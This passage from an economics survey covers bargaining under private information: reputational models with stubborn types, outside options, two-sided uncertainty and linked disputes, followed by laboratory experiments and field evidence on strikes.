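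A small difference in concession rates matters more as stubbornness becomes rarer, because players take longer to convince each other that they are stubborn. If player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.5, player 1 concedes at once with probability 0.60 when each player has a 1 in 100 chance of being stubborn, and with probability 0.94 when that chance is 1 in a million.

If both sides have the same patience and the same single stubborn demand, the loss of 20 per cent under equal doubt persists however rare stubbornness is. But if one side would concede even slightly faster than the other, the delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rare. Stubbornness alone can therefore explain a long dispute only if it is fairly common or the two sides are closely matched.

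In a version of the model that Shinsuke Kambe published in 1999, players agree at once even when each is equally unsure whether the other will give way. Both players are willing to compromise when they choose their demands, but each may then become unwilling to accept less, with a known probability. If the probabilities are equal and the players are equally patient, both demand half. If the probabilities are instead 0.10 and 0.01, the first player demands 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the division changes but they still agree at once.

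Anna Sanktjohanser studies a version in which stubborn players know from the start that they are stubborn and can choose what to demand. Fanning and Wolitzky report that in this version, an opening demand can again signal a player's type, and almost any division is possible. The single equilibrium therefore depends on assuming that stubborn players' demands are fixed in advance.

### When players can leave or expect news

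Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that the possibility of leaving can remove the reason to seem stubborn. Suppose the stubborn types demand 0.6 of the pie, but each player can get 0.45 elsewhere. A normal player convinced that her opponent is stubborn would leave rather than accept 0.4. Neither player gains by seeming stubborn, so two normal players reveal themselves and split the pie equally at once. An outside option worth only 0.3 would not have this effect, because a normal player would rather accept 0.4 than leave.

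Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci studied a search market in which firms and workers can leave one negotiation and look for another partner, so what each can get elsewhere depends on the next partner. They find that when the two sides enter the market in equal numbers and search costs are small, nobody concedes at the start. If stubborn types on both sides demand 0.6 of the pie, a fifth of it is lost even when such types are very rare. When one side is scarcer, reputation is one-sided instead.

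Shared uncertainty can also prolong the contest. Fanning considers a dispute between two political parties before an election that will change how much each loses by delaying. Neither party knows which way the costs will move. Both make aggressive demands and wait, hoping the other will turn out to have the higher cost and give way. A compromise could make both better off, but a party that offered one would give the other more reason to wait for the result. This delay can persist even when stubborn types are very rare and there are many possible demands. In Merlo and Wilson's model, both sides also wait for news, but only when waiting increases their joint gain.

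### When the seller's cost is private too

When offers are frequent and both sides know that trade is worthwhile, a private cost need not cause delay on its own, and nor need stubborn types that are rare and varied. Pei and Vairo (2023) show in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* that the two kinds of uncertainty together can cause delay.

Suppose a good is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller either 0.2 or 0.6, and only the seller knows which. The buyer names a price. The seller accepts it or names a higher one, in which case each side waits for the other to concede. Each side has a very small chance of being stubborn, and the possible stubborn types include a seller who insists on a price of 1.

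If the buyer knew the seller's cost and both were equally patient, they would trade at about 0.6 when her cost was low and 0.8 when it was high. Since he doesn't know it, he has to choose between offering 0.8 and offering 0.6. The seller accepts 0.8 at once whatever her cost, and he gains 0.2. If he offers 0.6, a low-cost seller accepts at once and he gains 0.4. A high-cost seller would gain nothing at that price, so she can credibly refuse to concede, and demands 1. The buyer eventually pays it and gains nothing.

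The delay has to be long enough to stop a low-cost seller from demanding 1 too. She gains 0.4 by accepting 0.6 and would gain 0.8 from an immediate sale at 1, so the delay must halve the value of the later sale. At 10 per cent interest, that takes about seven years. The buyer offers 0.6 if the seller is more than 50 per cent likely to have a low cost. At 60 per cent, this offer gains him 0.24 on average instead of 0.20, but an eighth of the possible gains from trade is lost to delay.

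Delay here lets the buyer separate low-cost sellers from high-cost ones, whereas in Abreu and Gul's contest it arose because the two sides were closely matched. The buyer can't use delay this way when the seller's secret is patience, because even a very patient seller would gain something by accepting his offer. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti studied that case in 2015. They found that when stubborn types are rare and all have fixed demands, the players agree almost at once, on the same terms as if the seller were known to be patient. Substantial delay returns if there are also stubborn types who wait before making their first demand.

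Separating sellers by cost is worthwhile only if the two costs are far enough apart. If the low cost were 0.4 instead of 0.2, a low-cost seller could respond to an offer of 0.6 by asking 0.8, and the buyer would concede almost immediately, so offering 0.6 would save him nothing compared with offering 0.8.

Pei and Vairo's result also requires stubborn sellers who demand the buyer's whole value. In work from the same year, Fanning excluded such demands and found no delay when the possible values or costs are closely spaced. Whether delay occurs can therefore depend on which extreme demands a bargainer might plausibly stick to.

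The same uncertainty can discourage investment. Suppose the seller can secretly reduce her cost from 0.6 to 0.2 by spending 0.3, which is worth doing because it saves 0.4. If the buyer expected her to invest, he would offer 0.6, and investing would increase her gain from bargaining by only 0.2. If he expected her not to invest, he would offer 0.8, and investing would increase her gain by 0.4. In equilibrium, she invests half the time and he offers each price half the time. The option to invest therefore also creates the risk of a long delay when she has not invested.

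### One reputation in two disputes

*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a player who bargains with two others at once and is either stubborn towards both or normal towards both. Everyone sees each concession. In a single dispute, a player gains by seeming more likely to be stubborn, but when one reputation covers two disputes, the player in both can be worse off than if the disputes were separate.

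Suppose a firm is negotiating with unions A and B. Each dispute is over a pie of size 1, all stubborn types demand 0.6, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The chance of being stubborn is 16 per cent for union A, 2 per cent for the firm and 1 per cent for union B. The table gives the average gains of normal players.

| | Separate, private disputes | Disputes that everyone can observe |
|---|---|---|
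| Firm, from both disputes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Union A | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Union B | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the firm concedes to union B, union A learns that the firm is normal. Union A might still be stubborn, but the firm is now known to be normal, so it has to concede to union A at once, as in Myerson's one-sided game. The firm therefore can't concede to just one union.

At first, union A waits. By holding out, the firm postpones two payments of 0.4, but only union B might concede, so union B has to do so at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2. As long as union B does not concede, its reputation for stubbornness therefore grows twice as fast. For its own reputation to keep up, the firm has to concede to both unions immediately with probability 0.5. If the two disputes were separate, union B would instead concede to the firm immediately with that probability.

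In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, linking the disputes never helps the firm, and it has no effect when the firm is at least as likely to be stubborn as each union. The disadvantage in this example remains even when stubbornness is very rare. If all three probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the firm would still concede immediately half the time.

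## What laboratory and field evidence shows

In a laboratory, experimenters can do what theorists do, which is change what each bargainer knows and leave the rest of the game alone. This is rarely possible in an ordinary negotiation. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, did this in a game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### One offer under four information structures

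Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with 374 subjects, each of whom was a buyer or a seller for 30 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each round. The good was worth 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30, with equal probability. The buyer named the price. Subjects always knew their own figure, but the experiment varied whether they also knew their partner's. Both sides had private information when neither knew the other's figure.

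If players care only about money, a buyer who knows the seller's cost should offer exactly that cost and keep the whole gain. A buyer who doesn't know it should offer 30, which any seller would accept. With a value of 70, he would earn 40 by offering 30, but an average of only 30 by offering 10, because that offer would succeed only half the time. Buyers who offer 30 keep about 85 per cent of the gain on average. Whether the seller knows the buyer's value should make no difference, because she only has to compare the price with her cost.

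The table gives the results for the last ten rounds, as shares of the possible gains.

| Who knows both figures | Buyer's share, predicted | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Only the buyer | 100% | 55% | 35% | 11% |
| Only the seller | 85% | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Neither | 85% | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Buyers got much less than predicted. Knowing the seller's cost was predicted to help the buyer, but it gained him almost nothing when the seller did not know his value, and it left him worse off when she did. The seller was not predicted to benefit from knowing the buyer's value, but it increased her share whether or not the buyer knew her cost.

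Fairness explains much of this. A seller who knows both figures can recognise a greedy offer and refuse it out of resentment. When the seller didn't know the buyer's value, buyers with a value of 90 offered 4 to 7 units less than when the seller knew it, which was about what buyers with a value of 70 offered. A buyer who makes a single offer to a seller who cares only about money has no reason to hide a high value, but these buyers did have one, because the seller's idea of a fair price depended on the buyer's value.

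Sellers also judged buyers charitably. They overestimated the chance that a low offer came from a low-value buyer. Among sellers who did not know the buyer's value, those with a cost of 30 were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer did not know their cost. Such a buyer could not see how little the offer left the seller, so he had not meant to be unfair. A standard model in which people simply dislike unequal payoffs also failed to explain the differences between the four versions.

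Refusals were about equally common in all four. This doesn't show that two-sided private information is harmless, because the buyer's lowest value was well above the seller's highest cost. A price of 50 would have suited every pair, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem did not apply. With only one offer, delay was also impossible. The design of *Bargaining and Deadlines*, a registered experiment, would allow a broader comparison because pairs bargain until a deadline, with values either private or known to both, and with or without discounting.

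### When more information causes disagreement

Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, also varied what people knew, but in talks about several items at once. In the set-up described in an earlier version (2021), pairs could make offers at any time on three items, about half of which were worth trading. Depending on the treatment, they knew only their own values or costs, had some further information, or knew everything.

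Subjects often traded the right items without knowing the other side's values if they could make offers on bundles. This supports the theory Jackson and colleagues developed for Alice and Bob's rugs. More information made agreement more likely when the gains were small, but it could backfire because better-informed people took more risks.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tried to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew. Their experiment was one of a series in which pairs divided points that were worth different amounts of money to each player. In theory, the pairs should always have agreed. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, report that 10 to 20 per cent of the talks in this series failed, often because one player wanted equal points and the other wanted equal money. A player can argue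 for equal money only if he knows what the points are worth to both sides, so extra information can create a new source of disagreement.

### A pie that only one side can see

In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991), pairs of players divided a pie that could be large or small. One player knew its size and the other knew only the odds. They could talk freely, and neither got anything if they failed to agree, which the researchers called a strike.

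The theory predicts strikes over the small pie if its size is less than the large pie's size times the probability that the pie is large. Under the same condition, a seller who can name only one price asks 150 instead of 100. Forsythe and colleagues found that this condition helped greatly to explain when strikes occurred.

Camerer and colleagues extended the experiment to six sizes, from $1 to $6, all equally likely. Their 110 subjects played 120 rounds each. In each round, a pair bargained by moving markers on a screen and had ten seconds to agree on a payment to the uninformed player.

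Some failures to agree are unavoidable if the players want to split every pie equally. With a $6 pie, an equal split gives the informed player $3. If he could pass it off as a $5 pie, he would pay $2.50 and keep $3.50. To make this unprofitable, the players must reach agreement on a $5 pie at most six times in seven. The same reasoning applies to each smaller pie, so the chance of agreement must fall as the pie shrinks.

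The players can avoid some of these failures by splitting large pies unequally. If the uninformed player never gets more than $2, the informed player has no reason to pretend that a $6 pie is worth $4, so they can always agree on pies of $4 or more. The table compares both predictions with what happened.

| Pie | Deals predicted with equal splits | Deals predicted with payments capped at $2 | Actual deals | Average payment when they agreed |
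|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% | $2.13 |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, as the theory requires, but more slowly than either version predicts. Nearly a fifth of the talks over $6 failed, although both versions predict that none would. Subjects did use both rules. About half the agreements on pies up to $4 were equal splits. For larger pies, 31 per cent of payments were $2 and 19 per cent were half the pie. More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds, a deadline effect that also appears when both sides are fully informed.

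Failures to agree cost the pairs an average of $1.13 a round, or 32 per cent of the average pie of $3.50. The equal-split version predicts a loss of 24 per cent and the capped version less than 10 per cent. Because only one player knew the size of the pie, the pairs could have avoided every failure by agreeing that the informed player would always pay the other $1. The uninformed players earned about $0.98 a round and the informed players about $1.39, if failed rounds are counted as zero. With the fixed payment, they would have averaged $1.00 and $2.50. But few people would call that division fair, since the informed player would have kept nothing of a $1 pie and $5 of a $6 pie.

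Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel used the same six pie sizes in 1993, but allowed only one offer. In one of their games, the player who knew the pie size made the offer. A selfish uninformed player would accept any positive amount, so private information should not have caused disagreements. Yet Camerer and colleagues report that payments and disagreements followed a pattern similar to the one in their own experiment.

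*Contracting under Asymmetric Information and Externalities* gives another example of people failing to reach agreements that are possible in theory. One player can carry out a project that affects the other. Both know that the project is worthwhile overall, but only the first player knows whether they would profit from going ahead without a deal. In theory, the two can always reach an efficient agreement if the effect on the other player is large. The results were broadly in line with the predictions, but pairs often failed to reach an efficient agreement even when the effect was large.

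### Repeated offers and a private taste for fairness

Fanning and Kloosterman (2022), in *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, treated a responder's taste for fairness as their private type. A proposer keeps offering ways to divide chips until the responder accepts. Some responders might refuse anything less than an equal share of the money, and the proposer can't tell which ones, much as a seller can't tell which buyers have low values.

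If a responder might refuse anything less than equal payoffs, the Coase conjecture predicts that patient players will agree on equal payoffs almost at once, however unlikely such a responder is, because other responders lose little by waiting for the same offer. The prediction is most demanding when each chip is worth three times as much to the proposer, who must then give away three quarters of the chips to equalise payoffs. Fanning and Kloosterman found in an experiment that behaviour closely matched the theory. Their earlier version, *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2017), also compared the outcomes with those of a single offer.

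Fairness and equilibrium reasoning are not always competing explanations. A selfish proposer may offer an equal split because the responder might insist on one, so an equal split in an experiment is weak evidence that the proposer cares about equality.

The evidence is less encouraging when the informed side's private information is about quality. In *Waiting for the Right Offer*, Ding and Lehrer (2025) studied buyers who did not know whether the seller's good was of high or low quality, an uncertainty that should discourage trade in the setting they used. News about quality that arrived during the talks made buyers less likely to lose money on low-quality goods but did not increase efficiency. Buyers put off serious offers until they had seen enough good news, while sellers, who already knew the quality, paid less attention to the news and waited for an acceptable offer.

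### When both sides have secrets

Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter tested sealed offers in eight experiments, published in 1989 as *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. Subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade. Their bids broadly followed the linear equilibrium, one of many the procedure has. This equilibrium realises 84 per cent of the gains when values are evenly spread.

An older review, *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures* (1984), is less favourable to sealed offers. In the experiments it covers, simultaneous sealed offers did worse than a single offer from either side, although theory predicts that they do better, by 84 per cent to 75. One possible reason is that the 84 per cent requires both sides to follow the best equilibrium, while someone who receives a single offer only has to decide whether to accept it.

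The review also found that neither the buyer nor the seller had an advantage under any procedure when their information was symmetric. In theory, a proposer with private information gets twice as much as a responder with private information. The findings matched the theory in one respect. When the seller knew more, letting her make the offer was the most efficient procedure.

People also hide their values when they gain nothing by it. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining: Persistent bid shading and the play of dominated strategies* found that bidders kept misstating their values even when honesty would have served them at least as well whatever the other side did. Rules that make honesty optimal may therefore achieve less in practice than in theory.

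Camerer and colleagues cite experiments by Kathleen Valley and others in which both sides had private values and could talk face to face or exchange messages. Bargainers who can communicate typically disagree less often than theory predicts. When they can make only one offer and can't talk, disagreement is more common and the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well.

It is hard to explain in theory why talking helps. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to every bargaining procedure, including a long conversation, and selfish bargainers would use the conversation to mislead each other. If people who talk achieve larger gains from trade than the theoretical maximum, some of them must be telling the truth when lying would earn them more, or keeping to a deal for reasons other than money. Ordinary honesty then explains the result better than any equilibrium between selfish players.

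### When neither side knows the stakes

Shared ignorance could also cause disputes about fairness, even when neither player is hiding information about the amount to be divided. Before running their experiment with pies of uncertain size, Embrey and colleagues suspected that the risk might create two competing ideas of a fair division. A player who receives a fixed payment may think half of the expected pie is fair, while the player who bears the risk expects compensation for it.

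### What strikes look like

Strikes provide the longest record of costly disagreement outside the laboratory. In the usual model, the firm knows how much it can afford to pay and the union does not. A firm that can afford a high wage agrees to one early, while a firm that can't endures a strike to convince the union that it can't.

Ausubel and colleagues illustrate this with a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors in Canada and the car workers' union. One union leader says that after a month on strike he might believe the company had nothing more to offer, but not after five days.

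They summarise the main facts, mostly from North America up to the 1990s:

- Strikes happen in 10 to 20 per cent of contract negotiations and last about 40 days on average in the United States.
- In good times they are more frequent but shorter.
- The longer a strike has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon.
- In one American study, wages fell by 3 per cent for every 100 days on strike, but another study found no significant relationship.

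The theory also predicts that strikes will be more common and longer when the union is less certain about what the firm can pay. Joseph Tracy tested this with American data, using swings in a company's share price to measure uncertainty. Firms with more volatile shares had more strikes, and their strikes lasted longer.

### Which models fit

In screening models, the union makes a series of falling wage demands, so longer strikes should end in lower wages. Only one of the two wage studies found this. The models also don't easily explain why strikes last so long, because if the union can revise its demand every day, the Coase conjecture implies that the firm will hold out only briefly for a low wage.

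Oliver Hart suggested that delay may cost little until the firm's inventories run out, which would make longer strikes possible. Another explanation is that the firm's private information also affects what a settlement is worth to the union. Delay can then persist, as it can with used cars, no matter how often the two sides make offers.

Signalling models, in which the firm chooses how long to wait before making an offer, have the opposite problem. The standard version predicts a dispute in more than half of all negotiations, although a fixed cost of starting a strike can lower this figure. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, cite a calculation by John Kennan and Robert Wilson that the predicted durations would match real ones only if the union's interest rate were implausibly high. In the earlier signalling example, the wait was about five years at an interest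 rate of 10 per cent, and shortening it to 40 days would require a rate of about 470 per cent.

In war-of-attrition models, each side waits for the other to give up. These models explain why a strike becomes less likely to end soon the longer it lasts, because the players most willing to concede have already done so. But in the simplest versions the winner takes everything, whereas wage talks usually end in compromise. Chun and colleagues think such models may suit disputes over something indivisible, such as whether the firm will recognise a union at all, which was the issue in many American strikes of the late nineteenth century.

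None of these models easily explains why strikes are more common in good times, since there is no obvious reason the union would know less about the firm then. Cramton and Tracy explain the pattern by noting that a union can hold out instead of striking. In a holdout, members keep working under the expired contract while pressuring the firm, for example by slowing down. They still receive the old wage, and the firm can't replace them. Striking becomes more attractive than holding out when inflation has eroded the old wage or when strikers can easily find other work.

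Cramton and Tracy's model matched the main features of American disputes in the 1970s but did less well in the 1980s. After President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981, more firms may have been willing to replace strikers, which would make holding out (working under the expired contract) safer than striking. Cramton and Tracy estimated the risk of replacement for large strikes in the 1980s and found that unions moved away from striking as that risk rose.

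Canadian bans on replacement workers provide a further test. Quebec introduced one in 1977, and British Columbia and Ontario followed in 1993. A study of contract talks from 1967 to 1993 found that these bans were associated with higher wages and with more frequent and longer strikes. John Budd had earlier found no significant effects in a smaller sample of manufacturing contracts that ended in 1985, before two of the three bans.

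Unions may also learn from each other's disputes. Peter Kuhn and Wulong Gu argued that some hold out to see how talks elsewhere in their industry turn out. Canadian manufacturing data from 1965 to 1988 fit this idea. Holdouts were more common when more union-employer pairs were negotiating at the same time, and longer holdouts were less likely to turn into strikes. *Learning from Strike* tested the theory in a laboratory. Subjects who could see earlier outcomes adjusted their claims, which made strikes less common. But they could not see how the earlier talks had gone, and because people also cared about fairness, the outcomes alone did not give them enough information to guarantee better results for everyone.

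### Why private information is hard to identify in the field

Researchers who study strikes usually can't observe what the firm was willing to pay, even after the dispute is over, and they often don't know who could make offers or how quickly. Ausubel and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore be too free to choose assumptions that explain a particular fact. Tracy avoids part of the problem by using share prices, but their volatility measures investors' uncertainty, and a union may know more or less than investors do.

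Chun and colleagues question whether unions are uncertain enough about what firms can afford to cause strikes. A firm that can't afford a raise could open its books. Once the least profitable firms had done so, the union would suspect that any firm that refused could afford a raise, so the next least profitable would have a reason to open theirs. A union can also learn a lot about the business from its members. However, accounts don't show everything about a firm's prospects, so some private information probably remains.

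Different theories can also make similar predictions. In a 1969 model by Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson, union leaders know that the firm will not pay what their members expect. They allow a strike because they would lose support by signing a poor contract, and they settle once the lost income has lowered members' expectations. The leaders learn nothing about the firm from the strike. This model predicts more strikes when unemployment is low and real wages have grown slowly, and the data confirmed it. Cramton and Tracy's model, in which the firm has private information, makes much the same prediction.

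Optimism is another rival explanation. A union and a firm may have the same facts and still disagree about who would win a strike, as in Yildiz's models. Chun and colleagues note that observers of a dispute may find it difficult to tell such a disagreement from private information.

Recent research on prices uses much more detailed records. Larsen (2021), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied wholesale used-car auctions, and Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied millions of online negotiations. According to Chun and colleagues, this work finds that private information has substantial costs. However, even detailed records of offers do not show how much each side values the item. If a buyer refuses to pay 9,000 for a car and the seller refuses to accept 8,500, the car may be worth less to him than to her, or both may have been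 bluffing. Researchers have to estimate their values from what they and similar people offered and accepted, which requires assumptions about how bargainers behave.

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter assigns the players' values and so knows them, but subjects also bring preferences of their own. Forsythe and colleagues found large differences in altruism and attitudes to risk, which the other player could not observe. A game in which both players know all the monetary payoffs can therefore still involve private information on both sides.
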